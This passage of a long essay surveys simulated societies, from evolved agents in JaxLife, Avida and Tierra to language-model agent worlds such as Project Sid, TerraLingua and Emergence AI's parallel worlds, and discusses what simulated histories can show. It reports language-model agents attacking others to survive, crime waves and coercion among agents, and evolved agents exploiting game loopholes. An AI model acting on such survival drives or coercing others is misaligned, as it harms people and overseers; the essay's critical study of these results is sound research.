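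The evidence for communication is weaker. Lu and colleagues found that agents' actions became more sensitive over time to small changes in the messages they received. So messages came to affect behaviour, but they may not have carried any information about the world. In a run with 256 agents, this sensitivity stayed close to zero, perhaps because agents had learned to ignore many nearly random senders. That population also exhausted its main source of food. With only 32 agents, no meaningful pattern appeared.

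The researchers programmed the most impressive machines in JaxLife themselves, rather than evolving them, to show what the simulated world allows. These robots patrol a line, carry agents or make a whole region fertile. The researchers also warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions, so one farming population is weak evidence of how often farming would evolve.

A group at Harvard has since run much larger worlds and repeated each experiment several times. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes grids from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Starting populations ranged from 128 to 32,768, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000. Each agent has its own small neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. The network has no memory and changes only by mutation when a parent copies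 it to a child. Agents need water and energy to survive, and biomass to build offspring. The total amount of biomass never changes.

On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, the first agents on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the beach. Over many generations this drained the sea of biomass, and the population shrank. In one run on a 256-by-256 grid, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

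Agents with a built-in compass could avoid this fate. In a comparable run, some began after about 150,000 steps to walk inland, collect what the dead had left and return to the water, a behaviour Bejjani and colleagues call mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at two million steps. In runs with a compass, mining evolved in all four at each of the three largest grid sizes, in three of four at 128 by 128, and in two of four at 64 by 64. It evolved in only one of the twenty runs without a compass.

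Four runs per setting is a small sample, so the researchers ran many more at two sizes, 192 in all. At any given moment, mining was about six times as likely to start on a grid of 512 by 512 cells as on one of 128 by 128, and extinction was about 25 times less likely. A larger population produces more mutants, and more of its members must die before it goes extinct. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study, as saying that a large population has time to recover from early accidents.

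Bejjani and colleagues also let agents attack each other in an all-water world. Some agents could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells, and others were blind. In the largest world, sighted agents attacked less than a quarter as often as blind ones but killed about three times as many agents per attack. They also found food more efficiently, and their populations averaged about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for the blind. The advantage in killing was less clear in smaller worlds, where blind agents sometimes crowded together. An attack kills everything in a three-by-three square, so even an unaimed one could kill several agents in a crowd.

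The Harvard group is now trying to run a single world across several processors, and Walsman hopes agents will evolve to be as clever as octopuses or birds. He told John that nobody yet knows whether this requires an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

### What selection leaves behind

The red food example showed that agents may not want what selection rewards. Selection acts only on what agents do in the situations they meet, so two networks that behave alike in all of those situations leave the same number of offspring, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Evolution will often find the simpler network first because it takes fewer mutations.

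The miners, for example, can detect water only in the cell they stand on, so they cannot head for water from a distance. Bejjani and colleagues tried agents with a compass on several other maps. All four populations survived on an island and on an isthmus, a strip of land between two seas. Two of four died out on a map with a lake, and one of four on a map with a channel. The researchers suggest that a simple rule works on the island and the isthmus, where an agent that keeps walking east, or keeps walking west, always comes to water. No such rule works on the maps with the lake and the channel.

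If an agent from the island that always walked west when it needed water were placed on the western shore of a lake, it would walk away from the water until it died. Agents that reach water leave more offspring in both places, but selection on the island could not distinguish agents that seek water from agents that go west. If the agent's ancestors had lived on many different maps, it would probably have something closer to a general ability to find water. That ability would help it leave descendants, but it would not be a desire to have them.

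Agents may also depend on regularities that the designers never thought about. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes another Avida experiment, in which programs evolved to count their steps. This surprised the researchers, who had not set a problem that required measuring distance. Counting steps works only as long as the distances stay the same.

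Agents can also meet the designers' selection criterion without behaving as the designers hoped. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) let small neural networks play video games and reproduce for as long as they stayed alive. In Space Invaders, where clearing the screen ends the game and the player's life, the networks evolved to shoot every alien but one and then keep dodging its fire. In Pong, they evolved to hold the paddle still at a spot where the computer opponent always returned the ball. Leaving one alien alive fits the survival criterion perfectly, but the game's makers didn't intend it. The Pong strategy also depends on an opponent that never varies its play.

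Thomas Kwa's plan to breed simulated agents for human values would have to deal with both gaps. The breeders might choose a poor test of kindness. Even with a good test, the agents might acquire a habit that looks like kindness only in the situations the breeders arranged.

### Why the novelty runs out

The miners kept going for hundreds of thousands of steps after clearing the beach, but they did not invent anything else. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive forms with no built-in limit on their variety or complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still don't fully agree on the definition. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists recreating such a process artificially as an open challenge.

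*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) observes that Tierra and Avida both produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out. Ray, however, described evolution in Tierra as open-ended. In his longest runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over, though longer programs are not necessarily more capable. Program lengths then stayed in that range. The populations went through long quiet periods and short bursts of change, and two of them died out.

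One disputed exception is Geb, a simulation that, according to Lu and colleagues, some researchers consider open-ended because it passed a statistical test for whether new adaptations keep appearing. Passing the test evidently does not settle whether anything important is happening. Lu and colleagues also call Geb relatively simple, and *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) concludes that no virtual world has shown a lasting drive towards greater diversity and complexity.

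Perhaps the worlds offer too few problems to solve. Once an Avida program performs all nine functions, it can improve only by doing the same things more efficiently. Other agents could provide an endless supply of new problems, since each improvement in one makes survival harder for the rest. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) argues from experiments with digital organisms that this pressure promotes complexity. Tierra gives some support for at least part of the idea. Ray put 20 kinds of self-copying program together with mutation switched off, and only eight survived. When he added a parasite, 15 of the 20 survived along with it. Yet populations full of parasites still settled into long periods without much change, so rivals alone do not seem to be enough. A world that allows complicated inventions is not enough either. JaxLife's robots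 can in principle carry out any computation, but the agents used them for little more than farming.

Another possibility is that researchers have not used enough computation. The biosphere is vastly larger than any of these worlds and has been evolving for about four billion years. Larger worlds helped in the Harvard experiments, but mainly by making the same behaviour appear sooner and last longer. Mining sometimes evolved even on the smallest grid. In the set of 192 runs, a world with 16 times the area made mining about six times as likely to start at any moment, whereas giving agents a compass sense made it about 35 times as likely. In Avida, the populations without intermediate rewards tested more programs but never evolved EQU. A longer run might have produced it by luck, but computation helps much more when there is something for selection to build on.

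Starting with more advanced organisms could shorten the evolution that a simulation has to run, but its designers would have to reproduce more complex organisms. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) proposes choosing the starting point *S* that minimises *C*(*S*) + *T*(*S*), with the two terms scaled to be comparable. *C* is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that point, and *T* is the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence. Using a rough complexity curve based on his own judgement, Hannun suggests starting with a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms. That would skip billions of years of evolution, but the designers would have to guess which features of those organisms mattered for what came later.

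Finally, these simulations may lack some mechanism that natural evolution has. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* argues that the results so far make copying, mutation and selection look insufficient on their own. Hannun points out that evolutionary algorithms usually fix the way genes translate into a body or brain, while in nature this translation has itself evolved. In JaxLife and the Harvard worlds, each gene sets one number in the network, and the simulator does the copying. Tierra is less rigid, because the copying routine is part of the program and can evolve. Some of its parasites scrambled pieces of code between programs in a crude form of sex. Tierra still stalled, but its programs had little to do except copy themselves. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* also mentions that organisms may create new mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended.

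The evidence that environments matter is the strongest. When Lenski and colleagues changed only the rewards, the number of populations that succeeded fell from 23 out of 50 to none. The Harvard group varied size in a similar way. The evidence for missing mechanisms is less clear, partly because nobody knows which mechanism to add. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) instead uses minimal models of how complexity grows through evolution.

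No evolved society has reached culture, institutions, computers or AI research, and even intelligence has barely begun to evolve. The Harvard agents have no memory. JaxLife agents do, so they can react differently when they see the same thing twice, but their networks do not change during their lives. In both worlds, children inherit skills through their parent's network, and there is no sign that agents learn skills from one another. Tierra's 61-instruction programs depend on their neighbours only because of where their code lies in memory. They have no expectations about one another, so this dependence is not yet an institution.

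## What societies of language-model agents show

A language-model society starts well past the point where evolved societies have stalled. Its agents can talk, plan and form expectations about one another from the first step, because the models that run them learned from human text. In experiments, such agents have voted, traded and preached within minutes or hours. But the models' training text already covered elections, markets and sermons, so it is hard to know what the agents worked out for themselves.

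### A model in a loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot walk, eat or remember yesterday. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls other tools. In *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, each step goes as follows:

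1. The harness sends the model a prompt. It contains the rules of the world, what lies near the agent, its energy and remaining lifetime, its personality, messages from neighbours, a short note the agent wrote to itself at the previous step, and the actions it can take now.
2. The model replies with one action, such as moving, giving away energy or having a child. It can also send a message, and it writes a new note.
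3. When every agent has replied, the program carries out their actions in random order, and the next step begins.

The model never changes during a run. An agent behaves differently from one step to the next because its prompt changes and because models usually answer with some randomness. After an agent dies, only its messages and whatever it wrote down or taught others can remain. The designers decide what an agent sees, which actions it can take and what goals to put in its prompt, and each of these choices can affect the results.

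### Taxes and religion in Minecraft

The best-known early case is *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera put agents into Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and build with them.

In one experiment, 30 agents lived in a village for 20 minutes. They all had the same personality and instruction, to survive together and create an efficient village. Each agent wrote itself a new goal every five to ten seconds, and the researchers used GPT-4o to infer jobs from these goals. Farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths appeared, and most agents kept to their role. When the researchers removed the part of the harness that tracks what other agents feel and intend, the roles became more alike and did not last. This fits Carley and Newell's view that social agents need a model of one another. The jobs themselves are less surprising, because they are ones anyone might list for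 the kind of village the researchers requested. A martial village produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic one produced curators and collectors.

The tax experiment had 25 citizens, three campaigners for or against taxation, and an election manager. The designers wrote a constitution that set the tax at about 20% of an agent's possessions. Every two minutes, the citizens received a signal to put their share into a community chest. Halfway through the 20-minute run, the manager turned the citizens' comments into amendments, the citizens voted on them, and the manager updated the constitution.

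Before the vote, citizens paid about 20%, although no police enforced the tax. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution so that the vote changed nothing, payments did not change. The citizens evidently followed the written rule, but that alone does not make the tax an institution. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so these agents might have paid even if they expected nobody else to. Researchers could test this by letting the agents see their neighbours stop paying.

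For religion, the researchers relied on a single run with 500 agents. They created 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them a strong drive to convert others. An agent counted as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours. But the total could never fall, because agents were never removed from the count, and an agent could be counted as an indirect convert for mentioning pasta only as food.

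The designers supplied the tax law, the voting system and the creed. The agents had more influence over the topics of conversation, which differed from town to town. One town often talked about ecology, and another was fond of pranks. *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents built on models of existing human knowledge "cannot simulate de novo emergence" of things like democracy or money.

### Prices and the rules of trade

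*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger society, opened to the public in late August 2025, in which tens of thousands of agents must eat, sleep, study, work and trade. Members of the public create the agents, talk to them and can give them long-term aims, so people influence what this society does.

Agents trade goods with pools rather than with one another. Each good has its own pool, which holds *N* units and *C* coins. A small purchase costs about *C*/*N* coins per unit, and every trade must leave *N* × *C* unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 100 fish and 1,000 coins, so a fish costs about 10 coins. If an agent buys ten fish, 90 remain, and the pool must then hold 100,000/90, or about 1,111 coins. The agent therefore pays about 111 coins, and the price rises to about 12 coins per fish.

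Fan and colleagues analysed more than 555,000 five-minute price records for 23 goods. As in real financial markets, very large price changes were much more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods tended to cluster. Apples became 184 times as expensive, the price of wood halved, and the price of fish hardly changed. The designers set only the starting prices, so these movements came from what agents made, ate and sold. The resemblance to real markets may come partly from the pricing formula, because a big order after a quiet hour makes the price jump whoever places it. Running the same pools with agents that trade at random would show how much of the pattern depends on language models.

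Among 11,856 employed agents, those with more education were generally richer. The median chief executive had about 8 million coins and the median cleaner 26,000. Fan and colleagues say they designed this link. The best jobs are open only to agents with high education scores compared with the rest of the population, and some also require better housing or a particular possession. In the researchers' view, the agents' sorting of themselves into lasting layers was emergent, though it may partly reflect the goals people gave their agents.

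A small experiment shows how strongly market rules can affect the outcome. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) let four buyers and four sellers make at most one trade each per round. The good was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The group's largest possible gain comes from three trades and is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. Four language models each played ten markets of five rounds under each rule, with the same values, costs and payoff instructions throughout.

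| Trading rule | How a trade comes about | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in turn and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices, and buyers choose or pass | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices, and sellers choose or pass | 66.2% |
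| Bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% |

The rules also determined who gained. Buyers received 83.7% of the gain when sellers named the prices but only 14.3% when buyers named them, so the side that set the price gave most of the gain away in both cases. The ranking of the models also changed with the rules. Gemini achieved the full gain in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous double auction, where Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4%. In bargaining, Claude Sonnet achieved 33.2% and Gemini 81%. A researcher who tested only one rule could easily have mistaken its effect for a trait of the model.

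Chupilkin warns that these figures describe one small artificial economy, not stable facts about humans or language models. Even so, they raise a problem for simulated histories, because a designer who supplies a market has already decided much about who will prosper in it.

### When culture accumulates

TerraLingua supplies much less. Its world is a 50-by-50 grid with food, 20 agents at the start and no existing laws or markets. An agent lives for at most 100 steps and dies sooner if it runs out of energy. It can leave texts on the ground for others to read, change, carry off or destroy. These texts outlive their authors, so later generations can build on them.

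The researchers ran eight settings five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the standard setting, food is scarce, agents perceive one step at a time, and the prompt gives only minimal guidance on what to aim for. Six of the settings show how much depended on these choices:

| Setting | Average survival of the population, in steps | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance on aims | 1,590 | 2.33 |
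| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents cannot see existing texts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents prompted to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to look for food or have children, and they soon died out. Giving agents a longer record of the past did not help either. The researchers suspect that the extra text overloaded the model and made its decisions less stable. They used a fairly small version of DeepSeek, and another model might benefit from the longer record.

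To measure whether culture accumulated, the researchers had a Claude model trace which texts had influenced later ones. In the standard setting, the longest chain of influence in a run averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Most texts were repetitive, and only about 0.2% in the standard setting scored as highly novel. Much of human culture also grows through many small changes to existing things.

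Chains were shortest when agents could not see existing texts, which is almost inevitable because agents cannot improve a guide they cannot see. The effects on behaviour are more informative. Agents in this setting helped one another less, attacked more often and split into more separate communities than in any other setting. A readable record therefore seems to support cooperation as well as store knowledge. The comparison is flawed, though, because hiding the texts also shortens the prompts, which the researchers think helped the populations live longer. Showing agents scrambled texts of the same length would separate the effect of readable texts from the effect of prompt length.

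Some agents wrote political texts. One, from late in a run, was an order for all beings to report to a certain cell, with a threat against those who refused. Agents responded with manifestos for freedom and voluntary collaboration, and within 200 steps there was a new command that threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The designers did not script this dispute, but how far it was the agents' own invention depends on how much they borrowed from existing writing.

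### Survival and crime

In Sugarscape, the programmers told every agent to go after sugar. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a similar world without telling them to survive. In the prompt, they listed the possible actions and how much energy each used, and explained that agents would die without energy and could kill others to take theirs. The agents looked for food, and in a separate test with plentiful energy they reproduced without being told to.

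The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell to zero according to the results table, although the discussion describes the opposite. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per prompt and that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

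Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rare once the situation was only a game. The same result fits a less dramatic explanation. The model may continue whatever kind of story the prompt begins, and stories about desperate survivors contain more killing than stories about players. A drive that one sentence can largely switch off is a doubtful example of a goal. (The sentence could also make a model suspect a test, which is a separate problem.)

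In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When the path crossed lethal poison, it complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked anyone. They also trace the survival behaviour to human text, which is full of people trying to stay alive. That seems right, and it means each model's habits came from outside the simulated world.

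In May 2026, the company Emergence AI ran five parallel worlds that attracted more attention. Each held ten agents with the same roles, tools and starting conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each powered the agents in one world for a planned 15 days, and a mixture of models powered those in the fifth. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents could hold town hall meetings, use a currency and form governments.

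The Grok world died out within four days. Yeni Şafak's *Grok AI society collapsed in four days in Emergence AI experiment* reports 183 crimes before then, while the headline in Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) gives 180. The Claude world had no recorded crimes. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson, violence* (2026), a brief news summary, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini world. It also reports that the GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes but died in large numbers because they failed at survival tasks. In the mixed world, Claude agents began using coercion.

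Emergence AI kept the starting conditions equal but ran only one world per model, so a second Grok world might have survived and a second Claude world might have had a crime wave. With ten agents, one early killing could change the rest of the run. The models also differed in more than their makers, since three were small or fast versions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was mid-sized. The agents had internet access and live news, so they could look up how humans handle a problem. Their behavior also depended on the tools they were given, because an agent can commit arson only if it has a way to start fires. The pseudonymous commentator aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, notes that the designers engineered the tools and incentives, and that nobody outside the company had audited the experiment.

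The change in the Claude agents is perhaps the most interesting result, but it comes from a single mixed world. If it holds up in repeated runs, it would mean that how a model behaves among its own copies is a poor guide to how it behaves alongside other models.

### A race between AI laboratories

None of these societies tries to build AI. An open-source simulation from 2026 comes closer by staging a race to AGI. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each play the company that made them, under the governments of the United States and China. Each turn represents a year, and a company can choose up to two of seven actions:

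- buy computing power
- speed up the construction of power supplies and data centres
- invest money
- build influence
- publish an argument that shifts someone's values
- reduce a rival's influence
- lobby its own government

Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini models check the moves, score the companies for alignment and the world for prosperity, and adjust the values of the two countries. The developers ran dozens of three-year games. Prosperity scores were higher in games where the companies messaged one another. News of an alignment breakthrough encouraged openness, while partial nationalization of computing power encouraged companies to hoard resources. The DeepSeek player repeatedly became more transparent and democratic than its assigned values suggested, and the developers do not know why.

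The scoring rule explains much of the companies' other behavior. When the developers gave more weight to a formula that counts resources, companies bought computing power and invested. When they gave more weight to the judges' alignment scores, companies communicated more honestly and held back in the race. Because the players did what earned points, the game cannot show which behavior a real laboratory would choose.

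The game's rules made other outcomes impossible. Companies always report their actions truthfully, so none can race in secret. A company's values can move by at most five points a year on a scale of 100, which rules out a sudden betrayal. The game also leaves out an important part of building AI, because none of the seven actions is research. A company can acquire the means to train a powerful system, but it never decides what goals the system should have or whether to release it. The developers call the game a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need more and longer runs.

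### Invention or recall

Suppose that agents in a simulated village begin to pay one another in shells. They may have invented money because barter was failing, or they may have copied it because their village resembled those in thousands of accounts of shell money in the model's training data. An observer would see the same payments in both cases. If the agents were recalling money, we learn very little from its appearance about whether another society would come to use it, because it reflects human history we already knew.

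TerraLingua contains signs that agents recall behaviour from their training. At the first step of a run, before they have interacted, agents greet each other and offer to cooperate. The researchers see the generally friendly behaviour as consistent with the way developers train models to be helpful. At step 23 of one run, an agent created an "energy share hub" that others could supposedly activate to transfer ten units of energy. Texts in this world have no physical effects, so the agent had reproduced a familiar form without the machinery that would make it work. At step 30 of one run, a text announced a "collaboration wiki". Agents facing hunger on a grid would be unlikely to invent a wiki unprompted, but models trained on the internet know the form well.

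These experiments are useful despite recall from the training text. If two settings use the same model and lead to different results, the training text alone cannot explain the difference. Chupilkin's agents knew about markets under all five rules, yet they realised 88.6% of the possible gain under one and 56.4% under another. Any society about to build AGI will also have inherited most of its institutions, as ours has, so agents that already know what a law is are more realistic for studying how such a society might change its laws.

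But comparing two settings cancels out only the habits that are the same in both. Human text describes how people act in famine, plenty, games and emergencies, and a model can reproduce different behavior for each. GPT-4o's response to the game sentence may be an example. Not every difference would carry over to agents without human knowledge, either. Readable texts may have helped TerraLingua's agents cooperate because the agents had already learned from human text what a notice or a set of guidelines is for.

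The more direct remedy is to train a model without the knowledge. None of these experiments did this, since they all used existing models. Developers could, for example, remove every passage about money and train a new model on the remaining text. This would be difficult, because money comes up in wages, fines, novels and figures of speech, and a model might still infer the concept from what remains. Developers could instead choose an institution with a known beginning and train only on text written before it. That filter is easier to apply, but it leaves much less text to learn from, and the ideas behind an institution are usually older than the institution.

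An easier method is to rename everything, for example by calling coins "blips" and giving the agents no familiar words for trade. But a capable model may still recognise the situation by its structure, as a chess player can recognise the game when the pieces have odd shapes.

A convincing experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text mentioned money. The researchers would first check that the model trained without such text cannot explain money or recognise a description of it, and that it does as well as the other on unrelated problems. They would then use each model to run many copies of two worlds. In one, any two neighbours each have something the other wants, so barter works. In the other, fishers want wood, woodcutters want salt, and salt makers want fish. No two of them can make a swap that gives both what they want, so someone has to accept a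 good they have no use for and trade it on. For example, a fisher could trade fish for salt, then trade the salt to a woodcutter for wood.

The researchers would look for a medium of exchange in what agents do, ignoring what agents call it. The sign is that agents accept something they cannot use because they expect others to take it. Salt is a fairly easy case because the woodcutters do want it. In a harder version, the researchers would scatter tokens that nobody can use and see whether agents come to accept them, and whether their descendants still do after the first users have died.

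If the model with full knowledge used tokens and the filtered model never did, recall would be the likely explanation, provided the two models were equally capable. If the filtered model used tokens where barter failed but not where it worked, that would be good evidence of invention. If it used them just as readily in both worlds, that would suggest some knowledge of money had passed through the filter.

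Even if language-model agents clearly succeeded in reinventing money, they would have started with a human language, including its words for promises, ownership and fairness. Their success would show that minds that already have these ideas can reinvent money. To learn whether minds without them ever would, researchers would still have to evolve agents from scratch.

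## What can be inferred from simulated histories

Suppose that researchers managed to evolve agents from scratch and ran a thousand simulated histories up to the eve of AGI. In 300 of them, one government rules the whole world by the time AI research begins. People might draw four different claims from this result, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
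| The outcome is possible | A world government can form before AGI | One run in which it forms, by a route that also exists in the real world |
| A mechanism is enough to produce it | Conquest alone can create a world government | Runs that allow conquest but block other routes |
| A factor changes how often it happens | Worlds with one continent unite more often than worlds with several | Two sets of runs that differ only in this factor |
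| It has a certain frequency among real civilizations | About 30% of real civilizations reach AGI under one government | Accurate simulations of the whole range of real civilizations, in the right proportions |

The thousand runs would settle the claim about possibility if the program had no serious errors, but they would still leave the claim about real civilizations far from settled.

### One run and one mechanism

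A single run can refute the belief that no world could unite before AGI. Epstein points out that every run of such a program is a logical deduction from its rules and starting conditions. This is true even if the program uses random numbers, because the computer generates them by a fixed procedure. So a world government in one run proves that those rules allow one. Whether the result applies to the real world depends on how that government arose. If the conquering army depended on food that a programming error had doubled, the run shows nothing about real armies.

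A simulated society can run even if its makers leave out an important mechanism. A world without disease would run, for example, and its cities would probably grow more easily than ours did. Researchers have to spell out every mechanism they include in the program, but they can leave others out without noticing. Holme and Tsvetkova quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who wrote in 1963 that a simulation will not run if its makers forget a necessary mechanism, but this is too optimistic for simulated societies.

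To show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, researchers need what Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, calls a generative explanation. Such an explanation shows how the pattern could emerge among agents with plausible minds, on a time scale that matters to humans, and not only that the pattern would last. For example, once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by switching to the left. That explains why the custom persists, but not how drivers first settled on it.

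A full simulated history contains wars, marriages, trade and religion, so a world government at the end does not show which of them was responsible. To test whether conquest is enough to unite the world, the researchers would have to prevent states from merging by treaty or marriage. If the world still unites, conquest is enough, at least for agents like these. It may not be necessary, because treaties alone might also be enough.

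The usual objection to generative explanation is that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Sugarscape and AIvilization both ended up with large differences in wealth, although the best jobs in AIvilization require education and Sugarscape has no jobs. Someone who saw only the distribution of wealth could not tell which mechanism had produced it.

Epstein accepts this, and calls it "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment". He proposes looking for rival explanations by starting from the pattern and using an evolutionary algorithm to find rules of behaviour that generate it. Researchers then have to choose between the candidates by collecting new data about individuals or experimenting on them. This would be fairly easy inside a simulated history, where researchers can inspect every agent. But we can use the simulation only to identify mechanisms worth looking for in our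 own society, and we need evidence about that society to know which one is at work.

### Contingency and convergence

Claims about how often an outcome occurs need many runs, and what those runs can show depends on how sensitive history is to accidents. History is contingent when small accidents make repeated runs end differently, and convergent when the runs end alike despite the accidents.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued for contingency in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, where he imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, note that Gould described two experiments, one in which life restarts from exactly the same conditions and one in which some tiny detail is different. A simulator could run both. For the first,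 it would have to change the random numbers, since the same ones would repeat the history exactly. For the second, it could change one small event, such as letting a chief survive a fever.

Accidents matter most when the effect of one change depends on earlier changes. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains this for mutations. Later evolution depends on earlier evolution if a mutation helps only in the presence of an earlier one, but not if every mutation has the same effect on fitness whatever came before it. The effect of an invention often depends on earlier changes too; for example, a printing press is of little use to a society that cannot read.

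Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argues for convergence: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Blount and colleagues reply that we rarely know how many lineages faced similar conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. They also list forms that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses and hominins, the group that includes humans. Kiwis, moas and flightless parrots evolved in New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats. With simulated histories, researchers could at least count the runs in which a trait never evolved, because they would know about every run.

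### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Biologists have replayed evolution on a small scale. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium with limited glucose. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

The populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, and that two typical populations differed by only a few percent.

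The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved this ability and grew several-fold. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) used the case to study how much evolution depends on its history. The two likely explanations were that the ability needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or that it needed earlier mutations that only this population happened to have.

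To find out, the researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some mutation had made it more likely by then.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked why the ability to use citrate took so long to appear. Blount and colleagues summarise the answer. In the original bacteria, the ability would have helped slightly, but rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have crowded out any citrate users. Once the bacteria had partly adapted to glucose, the ability became harmful. Further mutations made it slightly helpful again. By then rivals were improving more slowly, so the citrate users survived long enough to get better at using citrate.

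*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population in the experiment has evolved citrate use. Elsewhere, scientists have obtained new citrate users only by selecting for them intensely and for a long time. So one in twelve is an estimate for Lenski's conditions, and a rough one. By the standard calculation, one success in twelve independent trials is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. If Lenski had kept only one flask, he would probably never have seen a citrate user, and if that flask had produced one, he might have thought the ability easy to evolve. Human history is also a single trial, so reasoning from it alone could mislead us in the same way.

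Researchers could study simulated societies in the same way. They would save the state of each world at regular intervals and restart it many times from each point. If a world government forms in almost all restarts from after the invention of writing but in few from before it, writing, or something else that appeared around that time, made it likely.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Populations that started out alike usually evolved in similar ways, but the longer populations had been apart, the less likely they were to converge. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports contingency and convergence occurring together in bacteria that had used up their resources.

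Populations of bacteria that do equally well in the conditions in which they evolved often differ more in other conditions, because selection did not act on their performance there. Civilizations are very different from bacteria, but this reasoning does not depend on anything specific to bacteria. AGI would put a society in conditions that none of its ancestors had faced, so two societies might look almost the same just before they reach AGI and behave very differently afterwards.

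### Would similar agents always win?

Some writers on the long-term future expect different civilizations to produce fairly similar leaders, whatever accidents happen along the way. They are concerned with the agents who largely determine what a space-faring civilization does. On Earth, these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or ten thousand if power is spread more widely. Such agents would be the winners of a series of contests:

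1. Among possible chemistries, life based on carbon and water probably produces civilizations first.
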